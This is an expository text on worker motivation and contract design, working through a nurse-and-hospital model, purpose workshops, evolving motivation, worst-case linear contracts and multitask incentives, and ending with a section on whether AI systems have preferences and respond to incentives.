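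*Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) studies employees' understanding of themselves. A multinational consumer-goods company ran a workshop called "Discover Your Purpose", and the researchers randomized which of 2,976 white-collar employees it invited. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* (2026), employees spent two weeks writing about their childhood interests, a challenge they had faced and a time they succeeded. They then met four or five colleagues for a day to look for a common theme, which each turned into a short statement of purpose. A purpose in this sense belongs to one person, unlike a mission, which many people can share.

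The invitation raised the share of employees who left the company each year by 2.8 percentage points, from 13.2% in the control group. It lowered the share performing below the expected standard by 2.6 points, from a baseline of 10.4%. About half of this drop came from weak performers leaving and half from employees improving. The share earning a performance bonus rose by 3.4 points. Not everyone accepted the invitation, and the estimated effects of attending were about twice as large.

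If employees had known how well their jobs suited them, a few days of reflection should have changed little. The departures are consistent with some of them discovering that their θ was low. The improvement among those who stayed is harder to interpret. In the nurse model, learning the truth makes some nurses work harder and others less, but average effort stays the same unless somebody leaves. With the single bonus of 0.25, for instance, effort would go from 0.35 for everyone to 0.25 for half of the nurses and 0.45 for the rest.

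Ashraf and colleagues model the workshop as helping employees see how their work connects with their purpose, which makes effort less burdensome to them. They compare it to training that employees take with them when they leave. On that view, the workshop may have increased motivation as well as revealing it, and the results don't show how much of each it did.

The workshop made employees more likely to leave, but the company could easily have missed this without randomized invitations. When employees signed up by choice, the top performers were the most likely to attend, and participants were more likely than others to stay. Ashraf and colleagues estimate the company's rate of return at 3.8% if the improvement in performance lasts one year and at least 72% if it lasts two.

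The experiment suggests that an employer can improve both effort and the match between people and jobs without raising bonuses. It does not show that weaker incentives would have worked better, because it did not vary the company's bonus scheme. Virginia Minni, one of the researchers, told Chicago Booth Review that the result depended partly on trust. The company had promised not to misuse what employees revealed and not to cut their pay if they performed better. Delfgaauw and Dur's applicants needed much the same promise before they would admit to being motivated.

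## When the job changes what the agent cares about

It is unclear whether the purpose workshop revealed motivation or created it, and the same doubt arises on any ward where care improves over time. Suppose half the nurses start with θ = 0 and half with θ = 0.2, and a year later the ward's nurses work as hard as if the average had risen from 0.1 to 0.15. The staff may have changed, with motivated nurses replacing half of the unmotivated ones. Beliefs may have changed, because the nurses had underrated the job and now know it better. Or preferences may have changed, with each nurse's θ rising by 0.05.

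The best single bonus for the coming year is 0.225 in all three cases, but the cases differ in what could undo the improvement. Motivated recruits take their motivation with them when they leave. A nurse who has learned what the job is like will not unlearn it. But if the job itself changed what she cares about, a new policy such as the bonus could change it back.

Bosworth, Singer and Snower (2016) also distinguish temporary from lasting changes of motive in *Cooperation, motivation and social balance*. In their model, work in which one person's effort makes another's more productive tends to bring out concern for others, while a contest such as a promotion tournament tends to bring out self-interest. They take from personality psychology the idea that a motive can become a trait if a setting activates it often enough. A nurse who becomes more generous in a good team might therefore lose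 that generosity if she left after a month, but keep it if she left after ten years.

### Spending money to make workers care

In 2005 the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton proposed that an organization can spend money on changing its workers' identity, the kind of person they think they are. A nurse who sees herself as a member of the ward will feel that skipping a check is out of character. Akerlof and Kranton called this changed identity motivational capital, and Ghatak and Wahhaj place their model among several in which such investment can replace or accompany financial rewards.

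The nurse model gives a rough idea of when the investment is worthwhile. If a nurse has poor alternatives, training that raises her θ from 0 to 0.2 lets the hospital cut her bonus from 0.3 to 0.2 and raises its payoff from 0.09 to 0.16. The hospital should therefore pay up to 0.07 for each period the effect lasts. If her alternative is worth 0.125, the same training lets the hospital cut the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 and is worth 0.10 per period, although she works no harder.

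That second figure assumes that the nurse comes to care about this hospital. If she comes to care about patients anywhere, Fedele's objection to low pay applies, because her hospital must still pay 0.5 to keep her and the training is worth only 0.02. An employer therefore has a reason to build loyalty to itself and let others pay for building loyalty to the profession.

Ghatak and Wahhaj show that the effect on the bonus also depends on how the investment works. They compare inspiration, which makes effort less of a burden, with guilt, which makes a worker feel worse the further she falls short of some standard. Because inspiration makes the job more pleasant, an employer who had to pay a large bonus to keep a worker can now pay less. If the worker had no good alternative, the best bonus does not change. For example, halving the burden of every level of effort leaves the best bonus for an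 unmotivated nurse at 0.3 and doubles her effort.

Guilt makes the worker try harder but also makes the job worse for her. Suppose a nurse loses 0.05 for each unit by which her effort falls short of 0.8. If she has poor alternatives, the hospital cuts her bonus from 0.3 to 0.275 and earns 0.106 instead of 0.09. If her alternative is worth 0.125, the hospital has to raise her bonus from 0.5 to about 0.52 to stop her leaving, and its payoff falls from 0.05 to 0.043, so it would not want her to feel guilty even at no cost. Ghatak and Wahhaj add that Akerlof and Kranton did not consider investments that leave the worker worse off.

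Ghatak and Wahhaj use unemployment rates and workers' human capital as rough measures of workers' alternatives, and report that surveys of management practices are broadly consistent with their predictions. These comparisons can show which methods employers combine, but not that any worker came to care more.

### Why motivated workers do not end up together

An employer may also unintentionally change what its staff care about by choosing who works together. In the 2016 draft, Besley and Ghatak model employers who hire workers in pairs. A pair produces something worth π if both members work and nothing otherwise. Unmotivated workers need a bonus that compensates them for their effort. Motivated workers always work and enjoy it, but they dislike performance pay because they would rather have the employer's trust. Employers cannot tell the two types apart, there are more workers than jobs,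 and nobody can earn less than a minimum wage.

In an invented example, effort makes an unmotivated nurse worse off by 0.1, so she needs a bonus of 0.1 to make up for it. A motivated nurse gets 0.2 from the work itself but loses 0.35 if her pay includes a bonus.

| | Job with a bonus of 0.1 | Job without a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated nurse's gain beyond the wage | 0 | 0 |
| Motivated nurse's gain beyond the wage | −0.05 | 0.2 |

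Besley and Ghatak prove that motivated nurses can't gather in the jobs without bonuses. A hospital could offer two contracts, one of them without a bonus for its motivated nurses. If both types work, they are worth the same to employers, so competition makes their total pay equal. The contract without a bonus would then have a fixed wage 0.1 higher than the other, and an unmotivated nurse would take it and do nothing.

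A hospital that pays no bonuses has the same problem. Unmotivated nurses also apply, because they would rather earn the minimum wage for doing nothing than be unemployed. A lower wage would attract only motivated nurses, who get something from the job besides pay, but the hospital cannot pay less than the minimum.

This argument depends on competition, because Besley and Ghatak show in an appendix that a single planner who did all the hiring could separate the types. That result doesn't contradict the earlier proof that a lone employer gains nothing from a menu, since that proof doesn't cover workers who dislike bonuses as such.

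Every employer therefore offers all its workers the same contract and ends up with a mixture. An employer that pays bonuses earns π − 2c before wages, where c is the cost of effort. One that pays none earns π only if both workers happen to be motivated, which has probability μ² when a share μ of workers are. Bonuses are the better choice if

π ≥ 2c/(1 − μ²),

so the more productive employers pay them and the less productive ones may not.

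Besley and Ghatak assume that workers in mixed pairs then learn each other's type and pay, and that the worker whose type has the higher expected payoff tends to win the other over. In the example, motivated nurses are better off on average if more than a fifth of jobs carry no bonus. If employers' values of π are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, that happens once motivated nurses make up 78% of the workforce. Their share grows until everyone is motivated if it starts above this tipping point, and shrinks to zero if it starts below.

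The starting share of motivated workers matters because each outlook spreads more easily the more common it is. When motivated workers are common, more employers can do without bonuses, which makes motivated workers happier and their outlook more attractive. Besley and Ghatak find that average income is the same in both possible outcomes, since everyone works in both, but welfare is higher where everyone is motivated because people then enjoy their work.

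The decline of motivation depends on a delicate assumption about how much the motivated nurse dislikes bonuses. If her dislike were worth less than 0.3, she would be better off than her colleague in every job, and motivation would always spread. If it were much stronger, she would refuse jobs with bonuses, which the draft rules out while also assuming that unemployment is only slightly unpleasant. Her dislike must therefore be just above 0.3, in which case motivation declines only when nearly every job carries a bonus.

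Besley and Ghatak also concede that employers might learn from experience. If a firm pays no bonuses and still gets any output, it knows that both its workers are motivated and will try to keep them. Motivated workers would then gradually end up in the same firms, although some would still be mixed with unmotivated workers in the meantime.

### Three kinds of motivation

In the 2017 version of their next paper, Besley and Ghatak model a single firm. Some workers leave each period, and all their replacements arrive unmotivated. A randomly chosen existing worker mentors each recruit, who may also pick up the outlook of the staff in general. As before, the type that does better is more persuasive. Motivated workers also occasionally lose their motivation at random, so if they do only as well as unmotivated workers, their share of the staff slowly falls to zero.

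Besley and Ghatak first consider workers with what they call pure intrinsic motivation, who don't mind effort as long as the firm pays no bonuses, but don't enjoy it either. If enough workers are motivated this way, the firm drops bonuses. The motivated workers then do all the work without minding it, their colleagues do nothing, and both types are equally well off. If the firm pays bonuses, the motivated workers find effort as tiring as anyone else does and value the money less. They are therefore never better off than their colleagues, and their type disappears, even where the firm would have made more profit with a fully motivated staff.

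This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. Besley and Ghatak point out that workers who positively enjoyed their work could survive, and that a limited amount of motivation could also survive if schools or parents kept supplying it. The nurse with θ = 0.2 gains something from each success, so the definition does not cover her.

Mission motivation can last because it benefits the workers who have it. A firm can spend money on something that only motivated workers value, such as cleaner technology. This is profitable only if enough of its staff are motivated. When the firm spends the money, motivated workers are better off than their colleagues, so motivation spreads and the spending becomes more profitable still.

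The third kind is reciprocity. The firm pays everyone equally, and motivated workers respond with effort but punish colleagues who shirk, even though doing so also hurts the punishers. When there are few motivated workers, each loses a lot by punishing, and the shirkers lose little. Reciprocity can therefore survive only if the pressure hurts unmotivated workers more than applying it hurts motivated ones.

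The 2017 paper seems to understate how easily this can happen. Its condition includes the extra effort that pressure extracts from unmotivated workers but omits the penalties on those who still shirk. Suppose half the staff are motivated, costs of effort are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each shirker suffers a penalty of 0.25. Three-quarters of the unmotivated workers still shirk. If punishing them costs each motivated worker 0.075, reciprocity should decline under the published condition, because 0.075 exceeds the unmotivated workers' average cost of extra effort, 0.031. Including the penalties raises their average loss to 0.219, and reciprocity grows instead.

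### Two hospitals over twenty years

Both papers are working papers, and the 2016 one describes itself as a preliminary draft. The 2023 version of *The Evolution of Motivation* keeps only the mission case and gives a simpler rule for how the motivated share changes. In that version, Besley and Ghatak assume that recruits compare the two types' average pay. Next year's share is

μ + ρμ(1 − μ)(2G − 1),

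where ρ is the fraction of staff who leave each year and G is the chance that a motivated mentor wins over a recruit. If both types earn the same, G is one half and the share stays where it is.

This model fits the nurse example closely. Let π again be 0.6 and the minimum wage 0. A motivated nurse gains 0.2 from each success if the hospital has a mission and loses 0.1 from each if the hospital cares only about profit. The mission costs the hospital 0.03 per nurse each year. A quarter of the nurses leave each year. G rises by five percentage points for each 0.01 that motivated nurses earn above the others. With these invented numbers, the mission increases the current year's profit if at least 32% of the nurses are motivated.

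A hospital where 35% of nurses are motivated starts just above this threshold, and one where 30% are motivated starts just below it. The first adopts the mission and pays a bonus of 0.265. Its motivated nurses succeed 46.5% of the time and the others 26.5%, so motivated nurses earn 0.053 more on average. G is therefore 0.765, and the motivated share rises to 38% the following year. The second hospital doesn't adopt the mission, so its motivated nurses put in less effort than their colleagues and earn less.

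| Year | First hospital: motivated share | Bonus | Payoff per nurse | Second hospital: motivated share | Bonus | Payoff per nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.265 | 0.082 | 30% | 0.315 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.249 | 0.093 | 22% | 0.311 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.235 | 0.103 | 16% | 0.308 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 86% | 0.214 | 0.119 | 8% | 0.304 | 0.088 |

The hospitals begin almost alike but end up with different staff, different bonuses and a large gap in profit. The second hospital would have trouble noticing that anything had gone wrong, because its payoff rises every year as fewer of its nurses resent working for a purely commercial employer. The direction of change depends only on which side of the threshold a hospital starts on, though the invented values of ρ and G affect how fast it happens.

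In the 2017 version, Besley and Ghatak claimed that the threshold for adopting a mission rises when success becomes more valuable, but in the 2023 version they claimed that it falls. The later claim is correct in this example, where the threshold falls from 32% to 25% if π rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A hospital with a mission has more successes, so it gains more when each is worth more. The result is the opposite in the 2016 model because an employer that abolishes bonuses and relies on motivation may have fewer successes.

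### Looking beyond this year's profit

Both hospitals chose whatever was most profitable in the current year. If the second had adopted the mission at the start, it would have earned about 0.002 less per nurse in the first year and 0.001 less in the second than it did without the mission. From the third year on, it would have earned more, and its payoff would have risen towards 0.13 instead of 0.09. A hospital would therefore adopt the mission if it looked ten years ahead, but not if it looked only two years ahead.

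A hospital that started with 10% of its nurses motivated would have to be much more patient. It would lose about 0.02 per nurse in the first year, nearly a quarter of its payoff, and for fifteen years it would earn less than it would without a mission.

Besley, Ghatak and L. Xu study this choice in a 2025 working paper, which Ghatak summarized in his 2026 lectures. They find a critical starting share of motivated workers above which the firm should adopt the mission and always keep it. The stock of motivated workers then acts like accumulated capital and locks the firm into the mission. An impatient firm may give up before the investment pays off, so a regulation that forces a mission on it could increase its long-run profit. In the example, a one-year rule would raise the second hospital's motivated share from 30% to nearly 33%, which is enough for it to keep the mission by choice afterward.

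A founder who cares about the mission can have the same effect as a regulation. In 2023, Besley and Ghatak judged that the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's had kept its ethical sourcing after its sale to Unilever, and they suggested that its founders' commitment was the reason. But a company whose customers will pay more for ethical ice cream would also have a reason to keep its principles, so the case is weak evidence about its staff.

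A patient employer should also choose a different bonus, larger or smaller depending on the kind of motivation. The pure intrinsic type values money less than colleagues do, so a larger bonus widens the gap between them and speeds up that type's decline. When nurses are motivated by a mission, they earn the bonus more often than their colleagues, so a larger one spreads their outlook faster. If the first hospital paid 0.3 instead of 0.265 in its first year, it would lose about 0.001 per nurse, and the motivated share would grow by 3.4 percentage points instead of 3.0. The best bonus for a patient employer with a mission is therefore somewhat above what the 2005 formula gives. This conclusion extends the 2023 model, in which the employer never considers how bonuses affect recruits' values.

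A patient employer might profit in the long run from a fully motivated staff, but workers will not become or stay motivated if they expect to do worse than their colleagues, and the employer cannot commit to rewarding them later. Besley and Ghatak credit this point to Besley and Persson (2017). *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, the 2017 paper, starts from the puzzle of why similar organizations perform very differently, and treats an organization's culture as a set of values that can change.

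In Besley and Persson's model (published as *Organizational Dynamics*, 2024), senior managers socialize junior ones, and managers' values affect which projects they choose. The organization's main decision is how much to centralize, because delegation is safer when managers' values match its goals. The freedom the hospital gives its nurses could therefore affect their future motivation as much as the bonus does.

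Even a perfectly patient employer would invest too little from the workers' point of view. Ghatak notes that a firm choosing a mission considers its workers' enjoyment only where it raises profit. *Optimally Designing Purpose and Meaning at Work* (Cabrales and Hauk, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a firm builds purpose through repeated investment and loses some of it over time. A more patient firm builds more purpose, but a profit-maximizing firm invests less in it than a worker-owned one would.

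### Whether people change or only move

These models show how a job could change what people care about, but a motivated workforce is weak evidence that this has happened. The 2017 paper cites figures suggesting that about 40% of the American private sector uses performance-related pay, from under 20% in leisure and hospitality to nearly 70% in financial services. Besley and Ghatak suggest differences in intrinsic motivation as one possible reason for this variation. But it isn't obvious that leisure and hospitality workers are unusually devoted, and even if they were, they might have been devoted before they took the job.

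Surveys of purpose have the same weakness. According to HEC Paris' *why must economics rethink firm around purpose*, an account of Besley's work, trust in management, pride in the organization and the quality of the working environment best predict whether people find purpose in their jobs. Occupation and political affiliation explain little. Good management may give people a sense of purpose, but people who find their work meaningful may also think better of their managers, and people who don't find it meaningful may have left before the survey.

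To separate these explanations, a researcher has to measure the same people before and after they join, keep track of those who leave, and compare them with similar people who took other jobs. A rise in average motivation among current staff could be due to selection alone. If individuals change, the researcher still has to find out whether they learned something about the job or came to want something different from it.

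Randomizing who receives a treatment helps with the first of these problems. In the purpose workshop that Ashraf and colleagues studied, departures accounted for only about half of the fall in weak performance. The workshop also weakened the trade-off between meaning and pay across the company's jobs, but they attribute this to people leaving well-paid jobs that meant little to them. A researcher who saw only the remaining staff could easily have concluded that what those people cared about had changed.

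The workshop changed the priorities employees reported, and it narrowed the differences between men and women in preferences and in behaviour such as taking parental leave. This is the strongest sign here that people themselves changed. But an employee who has spent two weeks thinking about her life may report different priorities because she understands her old ones better, and that would count as a change of belief in the nurse model.

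The experiment also does not show whether an employer can raise motivation and then save on bonuses, as Akerlof and Kranton's approach suggests, because the company had promised not to cut pay. Virginia Minni told Chicago Booth Review that such programmes can backfire if employees begin to feel "like manipulated widgets". If she is right, a hospital that trained its nurses to care and then cut their bonus from 0.3 to 0.2, as the 2005 formula recommends, might lose the motivation that the training had produced.

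## Contracts designed for the worst case

If the job changes what nurses care about, last year's average motivation may be a poor guide to this year's. A hospital opening a new kind of ward may have no estimate of the average θ, which it needs to work out the best single bonus. But it may still be confident that every nurse's θ lies between 0 and 0.2. It can then choose a worst-case contract, which does as well as possible in the least favourable case within that range.

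### A range instead of an average

As before, π is 0.6 and the minimum wage is 0, so the hospital earns

(0.6 − b)(b + θ)

from each nurse. For any bonus below 0.6, this rises with θ. The least favourable nurse is therefore always the one with θ = 0, and the hospital should maximize (0.6 − b)b. The answer is a bonus of 0.3, which earns at least 0.09 from any nurse in the range.

The worst-case bonus of 0.3 is what the 2005 formula gives for someone who works only for money. It depends only on the lower end of the range for θ. The bonus would still be 0.3 if θ might be as high as 0.5, but it would fall to 0.25 if the hospital could rule out any θ below 0.1.

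The case for a small bonus depended on successes the hospital would have had anyway, and a hospital that prepares for the worst case assumes there are none. Offering a menu of contracts would not help either, because no contract earns the hospital more than 0.09 from a nurse with θ = 0.

The hospital could instead minimize its largest regret, where regret is the gap between what it earns and what it would have earned if it had known θ. As before, this gap is the square of the distance between the bonus it pays and the bonus that suits the nurse. The suitable bonuses run from 0.3 down to 0.2, so paying the midpoint, 0.25, minimizes the largest distance.

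| Bonus | Payoff if θ = 0 | Payoff if θ = 0.2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.0800 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.0875 | 0.1575 | 0.0025 |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.1500 | 0.0100 |

Regret only moderates the low-powered result because it counts both mistakes, paying an unmotivated nurse too little and a devoted nurse too much. A bonus of 0.25 is also best for a staff split equally between the two types, but only because their average is in the middle of the range. If nine nurses in ten were devoted, the bonus based on the average would be 0.21, while the one based on regret would stay at 0.25.

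An older criterion gives nearly the same answer. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Hurwicz and Shapiro studied agents with quadratic effort costs and an unknown parameter, and judged contracts by the principal's payoff as a share of the largest possible joint gain. In the nurse model, that gain is 0.18 if θ = 0 and 0.32 if θ = 0.2. A bonus of about 0.257 gives the hospital at least 49% of the gain in both cases, while a bonus of 0.3 gives it at least 47%.

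### When the agent may have options the principal does not know about

The hospital may also be unsure what its agents can do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects there are others, and has no idea how likely they are. The principal sees the output, such as the money a salesperson brings in, and judges each contract by its worst possible result. Carroll proved that a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of output, gives the best guarantee.

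Suppose a hospital hires a fundraiser and lets her keep a third of what she raises. She can run a letter campaign that costs her 200 in effort and is equally likely to raise 1,200 or 2,400. (The guarantee of 800 below is Carroll's own illustration, and the other figures are invented to fit it.)

1. The campaign would bring her an average of 600 in commission for 200 of effort, a gain of 400. She will do something else only if it is worth at least 400 to her.
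2. No action has a negative cost. Whatever she does, her expected commission must therefore be at least 400.
3. The hospital keeps two units of money for every one that she gets, so it can expect at least 800.

Now suppose the hospital instead pays her 600 if she raises at least 1,200, and nothing otherwise. The campaign is still worth 400 to her. But she may know a donor who, if she makes a phone call that costs her nothing, would give exactly 1,200 with a probability just above two-thirds. She would prefer the call to the campaign, and the hospital would then expect only about 400 after paying her.

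Carroll's proof replaces any such scheme with a straight line that never pays less and touches the scheme where the worst case occurs. Here the line is a commission of one half. It pays 600 on 1,200, as the target scheme does, and 1,200 on 2,400. The campaign is now worth 700 to the fundraiser, and since the hospital keeps as much as it pays her, it can expect at least 700. In other cases the line may include a flat payment even when she raises nothing, which the hospital can drop because it doesn't affect her choices.

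It remains to find the best share. If the known action produces Y on average and costs c, a share α guarantees the principal

(1 − α)Y − c(1 − α)/α.

This is largest when α = √(c/Y), where it equals (√Y − √c)². For the fundraiser, Y is 1,800 and c is 200, so the best share is one-third.

A linear contract isn't necessarily low-powered. If the hospital were certain that the fundraiser could only run the campaign or do nothing, it could pay her a ninth of what she raised, just enough to cover her effort, and keep 1,600. But the campaign would then leave her no better off than doing nothing, so any easy and nearly useless activity might tempt her to do that instead. The hospital triples her share so that she would be worse off if she chose an unproductive action.

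The theorem also adds less to the nurse model than it may seem to, because every bonus is already a share of output when success and failure are the only outcomes. For example, a bonus of 0.3 is half of a success worth 0.6.

### What the guarantee assumes about the agent

Step 2 depends on Carroll's assumption that the agent wants money, dislikes effort and has no other aims. If the fundraiser might enjoy some unknown activity for its own sake, she could choose it even if it earned her little or no commission, so the hospital could not infer that she was raising money.

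Carroll shows that the result still holds if these private benefits have a known limit. Suppose no activity could give the fundraiser a private benefit above 600. The best share to offer the fundraiser then rises from one-third to two-thirds, and the hospital's guarantee falls from 800 to 200. Once the limit reaches 1,600, no contract guarantees the hospital anything. Carroll therefore warns against using the model where an agent could gain a great deal from undesirable actions, such as stealing all the output.

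The best share thus depends on what the agent cares about as well as how much she cares. If devotion to the hospital reduced the burden of the letter campaign from 200 to 50, the best share would fall to one-sixth and the guarantee would rise to 1,250. This agrees with the 2005 result. But devotion to another cause that she could serve with the hospital's donor list would raise the share.

The fundraiser must also want the money. If she were indifferent to it, the commission would not make her prefer the letter campaign, and no share of output would give the hospital a guarantee.

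The other assumptions are less troubling. Carroll shows that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows a minimum cost for each average level of output, so the result doesn't depend on allowing for agents who produce a lot without any effort. Dütting and colleagues describe a version in which the principal knows every action and its average reward but not how widely the results vary, and *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) extends this kind of result to several tasks. Carroll's proof depends on limited liability, because without it the principal could sell the whole project to the agent for a fixed fee. But *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) finds that linear contracts are best even without limited liability if both sides have to put in effort.

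Carroll also proved that a menu of contracts cannot improve the guarantee, but a lottery over contracts can. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* that a principal does better by drawing the agent's share at random, and that the gain can be arbitrarily large. The agent still gets a linear contract, whichever share is drawn. Each share exposes the principal to different unknown actions, and a lottery spreads this risk. The lottery helps only if the agent's options are already settled when the principal makes the draw.

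*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* reports that researchers in active systems theory, a separate tradition of work on incentives, do not consider linear contracts better than schemes that compensate the agent's costs. Such schemes require the principal to know those costs, but in Carroll's model the principal knows only some of them.

### An agent who wants the work to fail

Suppose one nurse in ten believes the ward's treatment is wrong. She is an opposed agent with θ = −0.4. The other nine have θ = 0.2.

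The opposed nurse does nothing unless the bonus exceeds 0.4. Below that level, the hospital earns

0.9 × (0.6 − b)(b + 0.2)

per nurse on average, which is largest at a bonus of 0.2, where it equals 0.144. With a bonus of 0.4, the opposed nurse is just indifferent to working and the average payoff is 0.108. It keeps falling as the bonus rises further. The hospital therefore writes her off and pays what suits everyone else. (The average-based formula would give 0.23, because it wrongly counts her as supplying negative effort.)

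A bonus of 0.2 also minimizes the largest regret, at 0.01. The worst-case contract instead pays a bonus of 0.5, which gets an effort of 0.1 from the opposed nurse and so guarantees the hospital 0.01. The hospital's average payoff falls to 0.064, less than half of what it could otherwise expect. If θ might be as low as −0.6, every bonus up to 0.6 would guarantee nothing, and the worst-case criterion would rank them all equally.

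The principal can safely give up on motivating the opposed nurse only because the worst she can do is make no effort. Besley and Ghatak restrict effort to between 0 and 1, and their principal loses nothing from failure, so their model cannot represent sabotage. To include it, we have to add an outcome worse than failure, an action that causes that outcome, and the agent's gain from that action.

Suppose the opposed nurse can do harm that costs the hospital D and gives her a net gain of 0.005. She does it unless working or staying idle gives her at least as much.

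| Contract | What the opposed nurse does | Hospital's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.2 | Sabotages the work | 0.144 − 0.1D |
| Bonus of 0.5 | Works a little | 0.064 |
| Bonus of 0.2, plus 0.005 if no harm occurs | Stays idle | 0.139 |

If the hospital cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary failure, it can reward only success, and the high bonus is better than the low one whenever D exceeds 0.8. If it can recognize sabotage, it can keep the low bonus and add a small payment that a saboteur would forfeit, which costs much less than the high bonus.

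Pay may also fail altogether. If sabotage is worth more than 0.02 to the nurse and looks like ordinary failure, no bonus below 0.6 will stop her. If the hospital discovers the harm only after paying her, she can do the work, collect the bonus and still do the harm. The hospital then has to restrict what she can do or avoid hiring her. Under the low bonus, it would do better to leave every post empty if D exceeded 1.44.

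### When the bonus itself is the risk

So far, designing for the worst case has either led to a larger bonus or left no bonus that would help, but it can also lead to a smaller one. Suppose the hospital knows that a nurse has θ = 0.2 but fears that any bonus might destroy her motivation, for whatever reason. It earns 0.12 for certain without a bonus but can count on no more than 0.09 with one, because that is the most it can earn from an unmotivated nurse. The worst-case contract therefore pays no bonus.

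Paying nothing can still give the best guarantee when the possible damage is less drastic. Suppose each 0.1 of bonus might reduce θ by 0.07. Paying nothing is then still best in the worst case, even though a bonus would always raise her effort slightly. But if the hospital also allows that she may have had no motivation to begin with, paying nothing guarantees nothing, and the bonus with the best guarantee is again 0.3. The answer depends on which possibilities the hospital considers, and the worst-case criterion gives no basis for choosing them.

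A bonus can also do harm without changing anyone's motivation. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs in which the principal can measure only some of the tasks. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics feared would draw teachers' effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose a nurse divides her attention between keeping charts, which the hospital can measure, and bedside care, which it cannot. She is happy to supply 0.4 units of attention without a bonus and has no preference about how to divide it. The value to the hospital is the square root of the product of the two amounts, so it is zero if either task gets no attention. If the hospital pays a fixed wage and asks her to divide her attention equally, it gets a value of 0.2. If it pays a bonus of just 0.01 for each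 unit of attention to charts, she supplies 0.41 units but spends them all on charts, and the value falls to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is best in a case of this kind, even if the agent is risk-neutral. The sudden collapse comes from assuming that the agent finds the two tasks perfectly interchangeable. Their more general formula, for a risk-neutral agent who does some of each task, sets the best bonus equal to the value of a unit of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose a unit of charting is worth 0.6 and displaces half a unit of bedside care. If bedside care is also worth 0.6 per unit, the best bonus is 0.3. If it is worth 1.2 per unit, the best bonus is zero. If keeping good charts made bedside care easier, the bonus should exceed 0.6.

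So a cautious hospital that does not know how much charting displaces bedside care has a reason to pay no bonus. This is consistent with Carroll, whose principal can measure everything she values. A nurse paid a share of the whole value of her work would have no reason to neglect her patients.

### Low power without a shared mission

The multitask argument holds even if the nurse does not care whether patients recover (θ = 0). Holmstrom and Milgrom assume only that people enjoy working up to a point. The nurse may like keeping busy or talking to people, and be as content with charts as with bedside care. The hospital pays her a fixed wage because it cannot measure part of what it wants, whereas the 2005 argument for a small bonus depends on her devotion. Holmstrom and Milgrom separately consider the case in which both sides have the same objective. The principal should pay no bonus there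 either, but for reasons unrelated to measurement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from fast-food chains that fits this distinction. Companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. The restaurants were otherwise very similar, so a difference in mission is unlikely to explain the difference in incentives. They argue that a salaried manager with a sales bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, whereas a franchisee owns that value and looks after it. The comparison cannot rule out that different kinds of people choose to become franchisees and managers.

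The argument assumes that the nurse has some goodwill towards the hospital's goals, or is at least indifferent to them. She must be willing to do some work without a bonus, and to divide it as the hospital asks. A nurse who opposed those goals might spend all her time on charts, even on a fixed wage, in order to leave the patients without care.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two further ways to protect the unmeasured work. The employer can restrict what people do in working hours, which matters most when it cannot reward the unmeasured work directly. It can also divide the tasks differently, so that one nurse earns a bonus for keeping the charts while another looks after patients for a fixed wage.

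## What unknown AI motivations do to these results

Even the most cautious contracts so far, including Carroll's, were designed for an agent that wants money. A company that gives work to an AI system may know less about its agent than the hospital did. It may not know whether the system would do the work well without a reward, what else the system might pursue, or whether anything the company could offer would influence it.

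Most of the evidence concerns large language models, AI systems that can now carry out tasks such as writing software. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, which it learns to predict. They then often use reinforcement learning, which gives the model's actions a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring actions more likely. Like a bonus, the reward depends on results, but a model gets it during training and usually gets nothing comparable once people are using it.

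### Whether an AI system has preferences

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the principal–agent framework to AI but argues that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program into it. A nurse, by contrast, brings her own values to her work. On this view, conflicts with an AI system arise because nobody can specify its objectives completely and correctly.

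Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that a model's objectives emerge from training and may be unclear even to its developers. They give three meanings of "preference". Taken literally, a model's preferences are whatever its training reinforced. Taken metaphorically, the word only summarizes consistent choices, without any claim about what happens inside the model. It can also describe a standard that capable systems should come to meet, because a system that chose inconsistently in a market would lose money to others.

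The metaphorical reading is the least demanding, and researchers can test it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose, since a model's stated preferences may differ from its behavior. The models had similar preferences, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But it distinguishes this coherence from the ability to ignore economically irrelevant features, since a model could rank investments consistently under one wording and differently under another. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt (the instructions a model receives) and suggest reading their results as conditional on it.

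Even consistent choices don't reveal the value of θ. In the nurse model, θ was on the same scale as the bonus, but an AI model's choice between two tasks shows only which one it ranks higher. To calculate (π − θ)/2, a researcher would also have to know how the AI model trades off the task against a reward.

### Whether AI systems respond to incentives

*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested whether promising language models payment improves their performance on cognitive tasks, as it can for people, and concluded that it has no effect. It argues that a person can try harder for more money, whereas a model runs a fixed computation for each query, whatever the prompt says about pay. This explanation is less convincing for systems that can vary how much they compute before answering, since they have something like effort to adjust.

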